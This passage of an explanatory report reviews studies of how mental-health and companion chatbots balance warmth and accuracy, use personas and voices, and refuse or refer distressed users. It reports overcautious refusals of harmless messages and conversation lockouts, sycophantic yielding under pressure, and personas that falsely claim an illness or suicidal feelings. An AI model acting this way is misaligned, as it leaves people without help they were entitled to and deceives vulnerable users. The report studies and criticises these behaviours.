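A reply can be both warm and accurate, as the example about chest tightness shows, but it is harder to make a model do this reliably. The usual proposal is to use warmth selectively. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts, it got its best trivia score and lost only about a point in mathematics, but its counselling replies weren't warm enough. Training with matched tone had a similar drawback, as the empathy scores in the table show.

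Selective warmth works best when a message is either factual or emotional, but messages from distressed people are often both. Someone who asks whether a lump is cancer and says they can't stop crying needs an accurate answer and some kindness in the same reply.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for both sycophancy and validation. In 500 scenarios on subjects such as health, work and family, a language model plays a user who sends five messages, adapting each to the previous answer and often pressing for agreement. Another model then scores the whole conversation separately for sycophancy, including whether the chatbot changed its position without a good reason, and for validation. To validate well, the chatbot must acknowledge what the user shared, describe it accurately and leave personal decisions to them. It fails if it ignores a user's frustration or calls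 a merely frustrated user "traumatized".

Scoring sympathy and sycophancy separately matters because some earlier tests counted any sympathy as a sign of sycophancy. Training a model to do well on such a test could make it cold. In one of the researchers' examples, a user believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply says that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation.

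Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models and found that they tended to give in under sustained pressure. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but also colder and more dismissive. The scenarios are harder than ordinary conversations because the researchers wrote two versions of each and, where possible, kept one that another model had failed. The test therefore shows more about how current models fail than how often they do. No real user has judged whether the passing replies felt warm.

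Better training might remove the conflict between warmth and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. Their own training data was a random mix of everyday ChatGPT conversations reworded to sound friendlier, so it contained few examples of someone gently telling an upset person that they were wrong.

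## Role, character and voice

After deciding how warm its chatbot should be, a company still has to choose the chatbot's role, character and voice. The role is the job or relationship the chatbot claims, such as friend, peer, coach or doctor. The character is the figure users see, if there is one, such as a human portrait, a cartoon or an animal. The voice is the sound of its speech, if it speaks. Companies can combine these freely. For example, the mental health app Wysa shows users a penguin, but a penguin character could be a friend or a coach, and could speak aloud or only type.

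A chatbot's role, character and voice each affect what users expect. They expect a doctor to know medicine and a fellow patient to have had the illness. A human face or a lifelike voice may lead them to expect someone who understands and cares. A chatbot can meet some of these expectations better than others, since it may know a good deal of medicine but has never been ill.

Expectations may also change how people take the same words. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text chat and told them which it was. Among people assigned the AI, those who had preferred an AI rated it as more empathetic than those who had preferred a human, although a language model coded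 its replies to both groups as equally empathetic. The AI got clearly better ratings than the human listeners only among people who had preferred an AI.

Researchers could not assign people's preferences, so those who chose the AI may be easier for it to please. The human listeners were other participants rather than friends or counsellors.

### A doctor or a fellow patient

Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, compared two roles for a chatbot that invites Black American women to book breast cancer screening. They designed the chatbot with Cierra Sisters, a breast cancer survivor organisation in Washington State. Four versions showed a portrait of a Black woman called Ebony, who was either a primary care doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and who either gave direct commands or asked polite questions such as "would you like…?"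 A control version covered the same content without a name, a portrait or the word "I".

Each of 494 women aged 40 to 74 watched an animation of one version's opening messages. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted it and how likely they were to book through it. The last column of the table shows how many women described it as warm, caring or friendly in their written comments.

| Version | Trust | Likely to use it | Called it warm |
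|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 | 2 of 109 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 | 8 of 89 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 | 15 of 91 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 | 5 of 87 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 | 10 of 100 |

The polite doctor scored highest on every measure, but the evidence that it was better is weak. If all five versions were equally good, differences in trust at least this large would turn up 29% of the time, and differences in intention 7% of the time. The polite doctor did beat the control in separate comparisons, but the researchers ran many of these, so some could show a difference by chance.

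The test of politeness is weaker still, because participants rated the direct versions almost as polite as the polite ones (5.92 against 6.05). The researchers had expected directness to do better. In earlier interviews, older Black adults with chronic illnesses had preferred direct health chatbots because they seemed more factual and less biased.

On average, women rated the survivor chatbot about as trustworthy as the doctor chatbot, but in written comments several objected to the survivor's claim that a mammogram had saved her life. "She is just a chatbot," one wrote. The same woman suggested that a real survivor called Ebony could say she was using a chatbot to pass on her message. The experiment didn't test this version, which would keep the personal experience without the false claim.

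Participants complained less often that the doctor persona was inauthentic than that the survivor persona was, although a chatbot is neither. Perhaps people accept a job title as a description of what the chatbot does, but can't accept a claimed illness that way. The doctor role could still mislead patients into giving a scripted reminder as much weight as a medical opinion.

People disagreed about Ebony's name and portrait. Some were delighted ("Finally someone with melanin features"), and a woman in the control group wanted an African American avatar. Others saw a stereotype in the natural hair and big hooped earrings, or wondered why the doctor couldn't be "Dr. Melissa". Sixteen women (eleven who saw the doctor and five who saw the survivor) called the name stereotypical, inappropriate, patronising or offensive. They were about 4% of those who saw Ebony, though others may have felt the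 same without writing it down.

The problem arose even though the founder of Cierra Sisters chose the portrait and the name came from a participant in an earlier focus group. The script may have made the problem worse by quoting Black women's higher death rates from breast cancer. One participant complained that without the social causes, the figures suggested "some flaw in being a Black woman". Users may feel targeted by a portrait chosen to resemble them if the chatbot can't discuss what they want to know.

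### A chatbot that claims to have recovered

People who have recovered from an eating disorder sometimes mentor those who are still ill. Suitable mentors are scarce, and the work can bring back their symptoms. In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could take the role. They built two chatbots on GPT-4. They instructed one, RecoveryTeller, to speak as someone who had fully recovered, describing a personal struggle and then offering a related coping strategy. The other, WellnessBot, played a lay mentor with no history of illness.

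The researchers first gave both chatbots 73 Reddit posts about eating disorders. The two offered similar amounts of emotional support and information, but RecoveryTeller described personal experience in 68 of its replies and WellnessBot in at most one. The similarity in support and information makes the comparison fairer than most tests of personas, in which the advice often changes along with the role.

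Twenty-six women with eating disorders then used each chatbot for ten days, in random order, and compared them.

| Which chatbot… | RecoveryTeller | WellnessBot | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave more emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| created a stronger bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| made them more willing to talk | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| gave more informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| earned more trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
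| did they prefer overall | 9 | 13 | 4 |

Participants felt a stronger bond with RecoveryTeller but did not prefer it overall. With so few people, the difference in preference could easily be due to chance, and eight of the 13 who preferred WellnessBot said it depended on the situation. Some mainly wanted information and saw little need for a story first.

For many of the women, the stories made recovery seem possible and relapse seem like a normal part of it. But one said that hearing the chatbot had recovered when she hadn't "gave me a sense of distance and even deprivation". Human mentors sometimes have this effect too. Other women expected vivid accounts and were disappointed. The researchers had told RecoveryTeller to leave out numbers, body measurements and other details that could trigger symptoms, which may have made its stories safer but less convincing.

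Choi and colleagues told participants beforehand that RecoveryTeller's past was simulated. Many still believed that its stories drew on the experiences of real people who had recovered, and one assumed that somebody had collected data from such people. GPT-4 had presumably learned from accounts like these in its general training, but the researchers created the persona only by changing the prompt, and its stories did not describe any particular person's life.

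One participant told RecoveryTeller that she often felt like she wanted to die, and asked whether it had ever felt that way. It answered that it had gone through these feelings "a lot back then", and she expressed surprise that it had been through that too. The answer may have comforted her, but it was false, and she might have relied on it when deciding whether to follow the chatbot's advice. A user having a bad night may not think of a warning given weeks earlier, at the start of a study or in an app's terms of use.

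The women in this study accepted an invented illness more readily than those in the screening experiment. They had agreed to try such a chatbot, knew that its past was simulated and could question it for ten days. Ebony's story came in an unsolicited message meant to get something from the reader, so it may have looked like a sales technique.

### How human a chatbot should seem

A chatbot can avoid claiming a human past and still look or sound human. Ami Chat, a companion chatbot from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, speaks in short colloquial phrases and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* describes a study in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat once and said whether they would use a social chatbot in daily life.

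Older people were most eager to use the chatbot when they felt confident using it, when it seemed authentic (genuine and responsive) and when they felt close to it, as they would to a friend. Standard predictors of older people's technology use, such as ease of use and health, explained 26% of the variation in their intention to use it. How authentic, close and human-like the chatbot seemed explained another 27%.

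Among people who felt equally close to Ami Chat, those who found it more human-like were less keen to use it. But everyone encountered the same chatbot, so the study can't show that a more human-like design would put people off. People who found the chatbot more human-like probably also felt closer to it, so adjusting for closeness removes whatever is friendly about seeming human and may leave a sense of pretence. Yow Wei Quin, who led the research, suspects that people enjoy good conversation with a chatbot but don't want it to pass itself off as a person.

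Fang and colleagues cite earlier research that seems to conflict with this. In it, people who saw chatbots as more human-like, or even conscious, often had better social health and were less lonely. That is also a correlation, and it concerns wellbeing rather than willingness to use a chatbot. Both results could be true if many people dislike human-like chatbots but the few who like them feel less alone.

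Older adults in Singapore who rated their own health lower were more willing to use the companion chatbot Ami Chat, mainly those who had difficulty concentrating or were less satisfied with their lives. The people most interested in such a companion may therefore be more vulnerable than the average person who tests it.

### Agreeable and outgoing assistants

A chatbot has a personality even without a face. In *The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 140 older adults illustrated stories about Robin, a box-like voice assistant. Robin gives an older man reminders and emergency alerts and explains its reasons. Depending on the group, Robin was agreeable (warm and cooperative), disagreeable, outgoing or reserved.

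Participants found the agreeable Robin more empathetic and the disagreeable one less likeable. Highly agreeable participants were especially critical of the disagreeable version. Personality did not affect how intelligent Robin seemed, so a friendly manner apparently doesn't make an assistant look less competent, at least at first. Making Robin outgoing or reserved had no reliable overall effect on any of the seven ratings.

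The kind of explanation Robin gave also mattered. Some explanations used current readings from sensors in the home, and others used what the man had said or done before. For example, Robin might mention that the stove has been on for an hour, or that he has forgotten it before. Sensor-based explanations did better on five ratings, mostly in emergencies, where clarity also mattered more than warmth. The reserved Robin earned the most trust when it gave these explanations. A reminder of past lapses could feel like an accusation, particularly to someone worried about their memory, but the study did not test this directly because participants judged how Robin treated another person in a story. If the groups were equal, only about 35 people saw each personality.

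In *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, Haque and Rubya (2023) analysed 6,245 app-store reviews of ten mental health apps. Users liked personal, humanlike conversation, but lost interest when a chatbot replied unsuitably or made wrong assumptions about their personality. Users may hold a humanlike chatbot to a higher standard, since people expect someone who talks like a friend to know roughly what they are like. Haque and Rubya also warn that users can become too attached and prefer the chatbot to friends and family. Reviews can't show how often this happens, because most users never write one.

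Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 362 Indian school and university students aged 12 to 23 about mental health chatbots, and 48% were concerned about a lack of personal connection. One of 14 students interviewed dismissed the idea of confiding in a chatbot because "It's a machine. It doesn't understand feelings". Another said ChatGPT felt "more like an official thing". But of the 27% of survey respondents who had talked to a chatbot about personal issues, 79% had found it helpful. People who expected a chatbot to help were probably more likely to try one, so this doesn't show that chatbots would help the sceptics.

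### Penguins and other animals

Ebony, RecoveryTeller and Ami Chat all had human personas, and Robin was a box with a human name. The experiments on them therefore can't show whether adults find an animal persona comforting or demeaning, though there are reasons to expect either.

An animal character avoids some of the problems that human characters cause. It has no race for a designer to caricature, and users won't mistake it for a doctor. Users may also expect less of a penguin than of a human face, so a clumsy reply may disappoint them less. These advantages depend on the script, though, because a penguin that claimed to have survived cancer would be as dishonest as Ebony.

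An adult who has just received a frightening diagnosis may feel that an app's cartoon penguin makes light of it, or that the app is for children. Research on elderspeak gives this worry some support, because listeners find childish words patronising, but that finding may not apply to pictures. How people came to use the app probably matters too. Someone who chose it partly for its penguin is unlikely to feel insulted by it, but a patient whose hospital sent a link did not choose it. A study could test this by giving patients identical conversations with a penguin, a plain icon or a human portrait, and asking how respected they felt.

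### Text and two voices over four weeks

Mathur and colleagues measured reactions to a voice assistant in a story. The four-week MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang and colleagues tested daily conversations with a chatbot and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a formal voice (which they call neutral) or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned voice users to hear a male- or female-sounding voice. This matters because a voice's apparent gender affected listeners in the Chinese elderspeak experiments.

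The table compares each voice with text after four weeks, among people who used their chatbot for the same length of time. It also shows how outcomes changed with each extra minute of daily use. Problematic use means compulsive use that causes trouble in other parts of life.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | Each extra daily minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
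| Socialising with people (0–5) | no reliable difference | +0.03 (not reliable) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The two voice columns are based on random assignment, but the last column shows only a correlation because participants chose how long to chat.

The figures for voice are also less favourable than they look. The researchers adjusted them for time spent chatting, but the voices themselves increased that time. People chatted for 4.4 minutes a day by text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. A rough calculation can put the engaging voice's extra 1.8 minutes back:

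Emotional dependence: −0.11 + (1.8 × 0.10) = +0.07

Loneliness: −0.03 + (1.8 × 0.03) = +0.02

For the neutral voice, with 1.2 extra minutes, the same calculation gives +0.05 for dependence and about zero for loneliness. The published figures are rounded, and the calculation assumes they are in points per minute. All of these differences are small, but they suggest that people given a voice chatbot ended up no less lonely than people given a text one, and if anything slightly more dependent. A company deciding whether to add a voice should care more about this comparison than the adjusted one, because it can't hold its customers' usage constant.

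The neutral voice's apparent advantages disappeared with heavier use. With each extra daily minute, its users' socialising fell by 0.05 points more than that of text users, and their problematic use rose by 0.03 points more. The formal manner might have made long conversations less satisfying without making people stop. But people who choose to talk at length to a formal voice may differ from people who type at length, so this pattern doesn't show that the voice caused harm. The pattern also depends on a small number of people, since average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.7.

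How people felt at the start predicted how they felt at the end far better than the kind of chatbot they used. Two participants whose loneliness differed by one point at the start would typically differ by 0.88 points four weeks later, while the voices changed loneliness by at most 0.04 points. The corresponding difference was 0.87 points for socialising and 0.76 for emotional dependence. These correlations mainly show that loneliness and habits change slowly. They don't show whether the loneliest people responded differently to a voice.

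Another weakness is that the researchers took the starting scores for dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, since people can't report depending on a chatbot they haven't used. If a voice made people more dependent within the first few days, the starting score would already include that effect, and adjusting for the score would hide much of it.

Almost 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so curiosity may explain some of the extra time they spent talking. A limited search found no later trial that assigned people to different chatbot voices for weeks.

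### Whom people turn to afterwards

The MIT trial had no group that went without a chatbot, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships. This makes it more plausible that the holidays or the season caused the small overall falls in loneliness and socialising in the MIT trial, though the two trials used different chatbots and the 2025 study could have missed a small effect.

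The companion chatbot made people want more social contact. On the study's scale, their desire to connect averaged 1.95 after one week, compared with 1.46 in the word-game group, and the difference was similar after two weeks. This stronger desire could lead someone to ring a friend, but it could also mean that the chatbot had left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

Before and after the four-week MIT trial, its 981 participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for talking about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues found that preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when participants' conversations with the chatbot became personal. In the trial's main results, participants given personal prompts had shown slightly lower emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics. A user can therefore become less dependent by the usual measure and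 still be more inclined to discuss personal issues with an AI.

In experiments that assigned people to talk to an AI or a stranger, even a five-minute conversation seemed to affect which they would choose next. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for their next emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared regardless of which they had originally wanted. However, participants answered straight after the chat, and the only human they could have talked to was a stranger, so the results don't show that anyone later confided less in a friend, a relative or a therapist.

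People in distress may also reject a voice for reasons unrelated to how it sounds. In the survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 68% of the students preferred to communicate with a mental health chatbot by text, 6% by voice and 26% by both. Privacy was their most common concern about such chatbots, and 63% rarely or never discussed mental health with their families. A user in a crowded home can text silently, but people in the next room may overhear a spoken conversation about things the user has told nobody else.

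## Dismissive replies, refusals and crisis referrals

Someone who confides in a chatbot may get a reply that doesn't address what they said. Moylan and Doherty (2025), in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, asked eight mental health workers to play their own clients in conversations with Wysa and the companion chatbot Replika. When a social worker playing a victim of domestic violence told Wysa about the abuse, it offered her a grounding exercise, a technique for calming down by concentrating on one's surroundings.

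Such exercises can help with panic, but the social worker had described danger at home, and the reply dealt only with how agitated she might be. Another participant, playing a homeless person, couldn't get Wysa to take the homelessness into account. A crisis line volunteer playing a survivor of child sexual abuse mentioned the age at which the abuse had happened, and Wysa blurred out the number because it was under 18. This filter may exist to protect children, but a survivor could think they had said something unspeakable.

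Replika's replies were friendlier but no better. It answered a message about suicidal feelings with "you are important XOXO". It also promised the social worker that nobody would ever find out about their messages, which is dangerous because abusers often search their victims' phones.

The participants had less than two years' experience on average, and most used each app for well under an hour in mid-2023. Because they were acting as clients, the study shows that Wysa and Replika could give these replies at the time, but not how often they did or how a real client would have felt.

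### Four replies that can feel like rejection

The table shows four invented replies a chatbot could give to "My partner hit me again last night and I can't stop shaking."

| Kind of reply | Example | How the user may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the point | "Let's do a grounding exercise. Name five things you can see." | "It didn't take in what I said." |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't talk about that." | "I've said something wrong." |
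| Bare referral | "Please contact a domestic violence hotline." | "I should take this somewhere else." |
| Locked conversation | "This conversation has ended." The text box stops working. | "It's hung up on me." |

In a refusal, the chatbot declines to engage with what the user asked for, either openly or by changing the subject. In a referral, it recommends a person or service outside the conversation, and the referral is bare if the chatbot offers nothing else. Many replies do both. A lock is the most drastic response because it ends the conversation, so the user can't explain what they meant or ask for anything else. It may also come before the user is ready to stop.

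When a chatbot misses the point, it has usually failed to understand the user, so a better model may solve the problem. But developers build in refusals, referrals and locks as safety measures, and a more capable model will still use them if its developer wants it to.

### Neutral ratings and painful interviews

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 Americans, including 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. The participants read short accounts of refusals and rated the psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither.

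Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, respondents expected better effects over days or months (4.07) than within a few hours (3.49).

These averages are close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely (the standard deviations were 1.70 for professionals and 1.92 for users), so some respondents must have considered a refusal harmful and others helpful. With so few respondents and so much variation, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

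Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support, so most were judging other people's experiences. Tang and colleagues drew the accounts from news stories and Reddit posts, most of them negative, which may have lowered the ratings. The long-term ratings are also mostly predictions.

The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The users described feeling ashamed, angry and betrayed. But they were volunteers, and three of the six used a chatbot for companionship, so they may have been hurt more than most users would be.

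Tang and colleagues used the interviews to divide a refusal into five phases: the expectations a user brings, the message that triggers the refusal, the wording of the refusal, the referral that often follows, and what the user does afterwards. Most safety tests check only whether the model refuses when it should.

Expectations affected how much a refusal hurt. One man had read newspaper articles about people befriending chatbots and heard friends praise ChatGPT. When it refused to discuss something, he thought, "how dare you? You're my friend". Another considered it a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online quarrel. Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people confide in them. Therapists already do this by telling new patients when they would have to break confidentiality.

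Some refusals followed harmless messages. A man over 65 remarked, without asking for advice, that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. The conversation no longer felt private to him, and he began to wonder what would happen to the things he had said. When a woman was exploring the ritual use of a prayer, a chatbot told her, "I can't break curses for you."

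Both would have preferred the chatbot to ask what they meant. One professional said she would ask even if a request were alarming. If a client wanted to know where to find methamphetamine, she would ask what the client hoped to get from it, since a landlord might be willing to accept the drug instead of rent. Asking would prevent many mistaken refusals, although someone with a harmful purpose could lie.

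### The wording of a refusal

The users distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones, in which the chatbot moves the conversation to another topic. A woman who used ChatGPT for companionship felt ashamed when it told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. Soft refusals seemed gentler at first, but she later came to see them as "camouflage" because they were hidden in paragraphs that appeared to continue the conversation. She couldn't tell whether the chatbot was responding to her or avoiding the subject. She came to prefer hard refusals because she at least knew that something she said had triggered them.

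This is one person's experience, but it suggests that softer refusals can have drawbacks. A company that replaces open refusals with changes of subject may get fewer complaints from new users but make regular users suspicious of everything the chatbot writes.

Users also wanted the chatbot to present a refusal as its own limitation, not as their fault. The same woman liked Replika's line "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." It avoids blaming the user, but it is honest only if the chatbot is learning. If the company has blocked the topic permanently, a truthful alternative would be "I'm not able to discuss this, but you did nothing wrong by bringing it up."

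Blame matters most for people who already think badly of themselves. One therapist warned that a hopeless or depressed person would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another professional suggested acknowledging the person's feelings before directing them elsewhere. Both points are plausible, but Tang and colleagues did not test whether any particular wording reduces distress.

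### Why a referral can feel like a brush-off

How people felt about a referral depended partly on whether they could use it. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as his friend was angry when it told him to seek help, but later decided it "did the right thing". He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

The man who had mentioned being tired after drinking felt "infantilized" by the advice to see a doctor. He said he had a computer and a telephone and knew that doctors existed. Such a referral can be patronising even without pet names or baby talk, because it presents something obvious as if the user might not have thought of it.

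Others knew about a service but had reasons to avoid it. One woman distrusted 988, the US suicide and crisis line, because it had once checked her location, and she feared that a call could bring the police. Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines sometimes do send emergency services without the caller's agreement when they judge the danger to be imminent. A chatbot therefore can't honestly tell her that this never happens, but it could explain when it does and help her think of someone else to contact.

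Most of the professionals supported referrals despite these problems. One conceded that a crisis number on its own could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". She proposed asking whether the person would be more likely to use a phone line or a text line. This gives them a choice and keeps the conversation going.

Another professional suggested that the chatbot could later ask whom the user had called, since people don't like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. That might work, but it would use the user's attachment to the chatbot as pressure. A user who hadn't called anyone might lie or stop using the chatbot.

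### The case for firm refusals

The strongest reason to refuse firmly is that information that helps a person hurt themselves can cause irreversible harm, while someone upset by a refusal may recover or find help elsewhere. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Adam Raine died after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

A chatbot also can't see a user, check their story or send anyone to their home. Clarifying questions help honest users but also let a determined one supply an acceptable reason. A simple rule is easier for a developer to test and should be harder for a user to weaken over a long conversation.

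Several of the clinicians interviewed by Tang and colleagues made a similar argument from their duty to do no harm. One thought it best to defer to human professionals, since nobody knows how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's reply. This clinician accepted that a user might feel abandoned, but pointed out that users could misinterpret any other reply too.

This is a good argument for withholding dangerous information, whatever the user says, but a weaker one for refusing to talk about the person's feelings. A chatbot can decline to discuss methods of self-harm and still ask whether the user is safe. Continuing to talk carries risks, because each new reply is another chance for the model to make a mistake, and a person who feels better after chatting may put off calling anyone. But some people use chatbots because they can't afford or don't trust the services a referral would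 send them to, and a refusal may leave them with nobody to talk to.

### Abrupt endings

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological damage a chatbot may do by suddenly ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They call the harm secondary because it comes from the safety measure rather than the problem the person wanted to discuss. Their examples include a post on the social network RedNote by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted.

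According to Ni and Yang, a person who has confided in a chatbot and felt safe loses that support when they need it most if the chatbot automatically cuts them off in a crisis. They may feel rejected or ashamed, and become less willing to ask anyone for help. Ni and Yang compare this to therapy, where ending treatment without preparation counts as abandonment. Unlike an automatic cutoff, a clinician who has to intervene in a crisis can stay with the patient and explain the intervention.

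The concept is a hypothesis, and Ni and Yang present it as one. To test it, researchers would have to separate the harm done by the refusal from the distress the person already felt. They should also distinguish locked conversations from replies that only give a referral. The definition covers conversations that end, but Ni and Yang's examples include "If you are in crisis, please call 988", after which a user may still be able to type.

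Ni and Yang also propose a remedy, the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot would explain its limits before a sensitive topic came up. If one did, the chatbot would:

1. pause instead of stopping, and acknowledge the person's feelings;
2. explain in plain language that a safety rule limits what it can discuss, and that the limit comes from its design and not from anything the user did;
3. offer two to four options, such as drafting a message to a trusted person or planning a call to a helpline;
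4. help the user prepare for the option they chose, and check that the plan works for them;
5. summarise what they had done and explain how they could return to the conversation.

This list condenses ten steps, which is a lot to take someone through in a crisis. Nobody has shown that the standard works, and Ni and Yang call for randomised trials. They warn that the gentler steps might prolong dangerous conversations. Ni declares an interest as the founder of an organisation that explores how people interact with AI in mental health.

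Some of the sample wording needs work. "Let's slow down for a moment" resembles the calming phrases that annoyed users of GPT-5.2 Instant, and "what's safe for both of us" implies that the chatbot is in danger too. The question about what might make reaching out feel easier is more promising because it invites the user to name an obstacle.

### Refusing in the same words

A chatbot can also keep a conversation open but make it useless by repeating itself. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had a language model play users in 298 emotionally or ethically difficult scenarios and talk to five chatbots. In one example, a user asks why they should care about harming an insured shop, and the chatbot answers, "I cannot encourage illegal behavior." The user argues that nobody is getting hurt, and the chatbot repeats exactly the same sentence.

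Deng and colleagues call this "refusal looping" and describe the result as an "interactional dead end", in which the user gets angrier or leaves while the chatbot's position never changes. They recommend that the chatbot keep the limit but respond to what the user has just said and offer another way forward.

The study can't show that repetition made anyone angrier, because the simulated users were instructed to escalate on a schedule. Many of them were also defending bad behaviour rather than disclosing distress, and the chatbots, which included GPT-4o and two Llama models, are now old. Still, a refusal repeated word for word can't address anything the user has added since the first one, so if they have just explained that they misspoke or are frightened, the chatbot appears not to have read it.

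### What happens when the user declines help

Referrals can become repetitive in the same way, or the chatbot can stop giving them. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, using 2,550 scripted conversations. Each opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Once a reply contained no referral, or after the tenth refusal, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

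Every chatbot initially recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of cases it did so in its first reply. The researchers then counted how many times the user could decline before the recommendations stopped. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The table shows six of the chatbots. The first four columns of figures are percentages of replies to a user who had declined help. The last column is the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot recommended help again after the subject changed.

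| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way | Offered to keep talking | Returned to the referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5 | 97.4 | 2.4 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6 | 97.0 | 1.0 | 97.7 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 96.7 | 8.0 |
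| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

The seriousness of the disclosure made less difference than the choice of chatbot. On average, chatbots kept recommending help through 3.0 refusals when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 when the user had stated an intention to act. Severity mattered more after the subject had changed. Chatbots then returned to the referral in 40% of conversations involving a passive wish and 68% of those involving a stated intention.

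The researchers could compare an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every case. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's two pairs, by about half. The two Claude pairs had started near zero, and Gemini Flash remained near the maximum. The researchers don't explain the declines. One guess is that developers were responding to complaints about intrusive referrals.

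A low persistence score doesn't always mean that a chatbot stopped trying to refer the user to help. The script moved on to medieval history after the first reply that contained no referral, and the user almost never answered questions about safety. A chatbot that asked such a question, intending to suggest help again after the answer, would therefore get the same score as one that had dropped the subject. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time and returned to the referral in 76% of conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clearer case of dropping the subject, since it returned to the referral in only 1.3%.

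The tests used a developer interface, without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add, and involved no human users.

### Why dropping the referral and repeating it both fail

People often refuse a first suggestion to seek help, but they may accept a later one. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of people call a crisis line when one appears in their search results about suicide, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If a chatbot stops suggesting help from another person after one refusal, it will often do so with the people who need that help most.

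When a chatbot stops recommending help, it may also confirm the user's belief that nobody else can help. The chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When the scripted user wanted to keep talking to it, Claude Opus 5 promised that it was "not going anywhere". It sensibly checked whether the user was safe, but no longer mentioned anyone who could come in person.

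Repeating the referral avoids this mistake but ignores the reason the person declined. Someone who fears a visit from the police, can't pay for a therapist or had a bad experience with a crisis line gets the same number again. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help but rarely asked about safety or offered to keep talking, so a user could reasonably conclude that it wanted to be rid of them. Repeated instructions may also provoke reactance, as direct orders did in the study by Cox and colleagues, though nobody in that study was in crisis.

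Suicide prevention courses teach teachers and other laypeople to ask directly about suicide, find out what is keeping the person from getting help, and work with the person to solve that problem. Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked about such obstacles. Persistent chatbots wrote most of the replies urging outside help, so the percentage mainly reflects their behavior, but no chatbot in the study asked often.

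If a user doesn't want to call a crisis line, a chatbot could ask, "What puts you off calling?" If they are afraid that their family will overhear, it could suggest a text line. If they don't want to talk to a stranger, it could help them write to a friend. This would at least respond to what the person said. It is unknown whether it would lead more people to get help. Earlier programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes to it but, on average, didn't make them more likely to seek help.

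### The duty to refer in California

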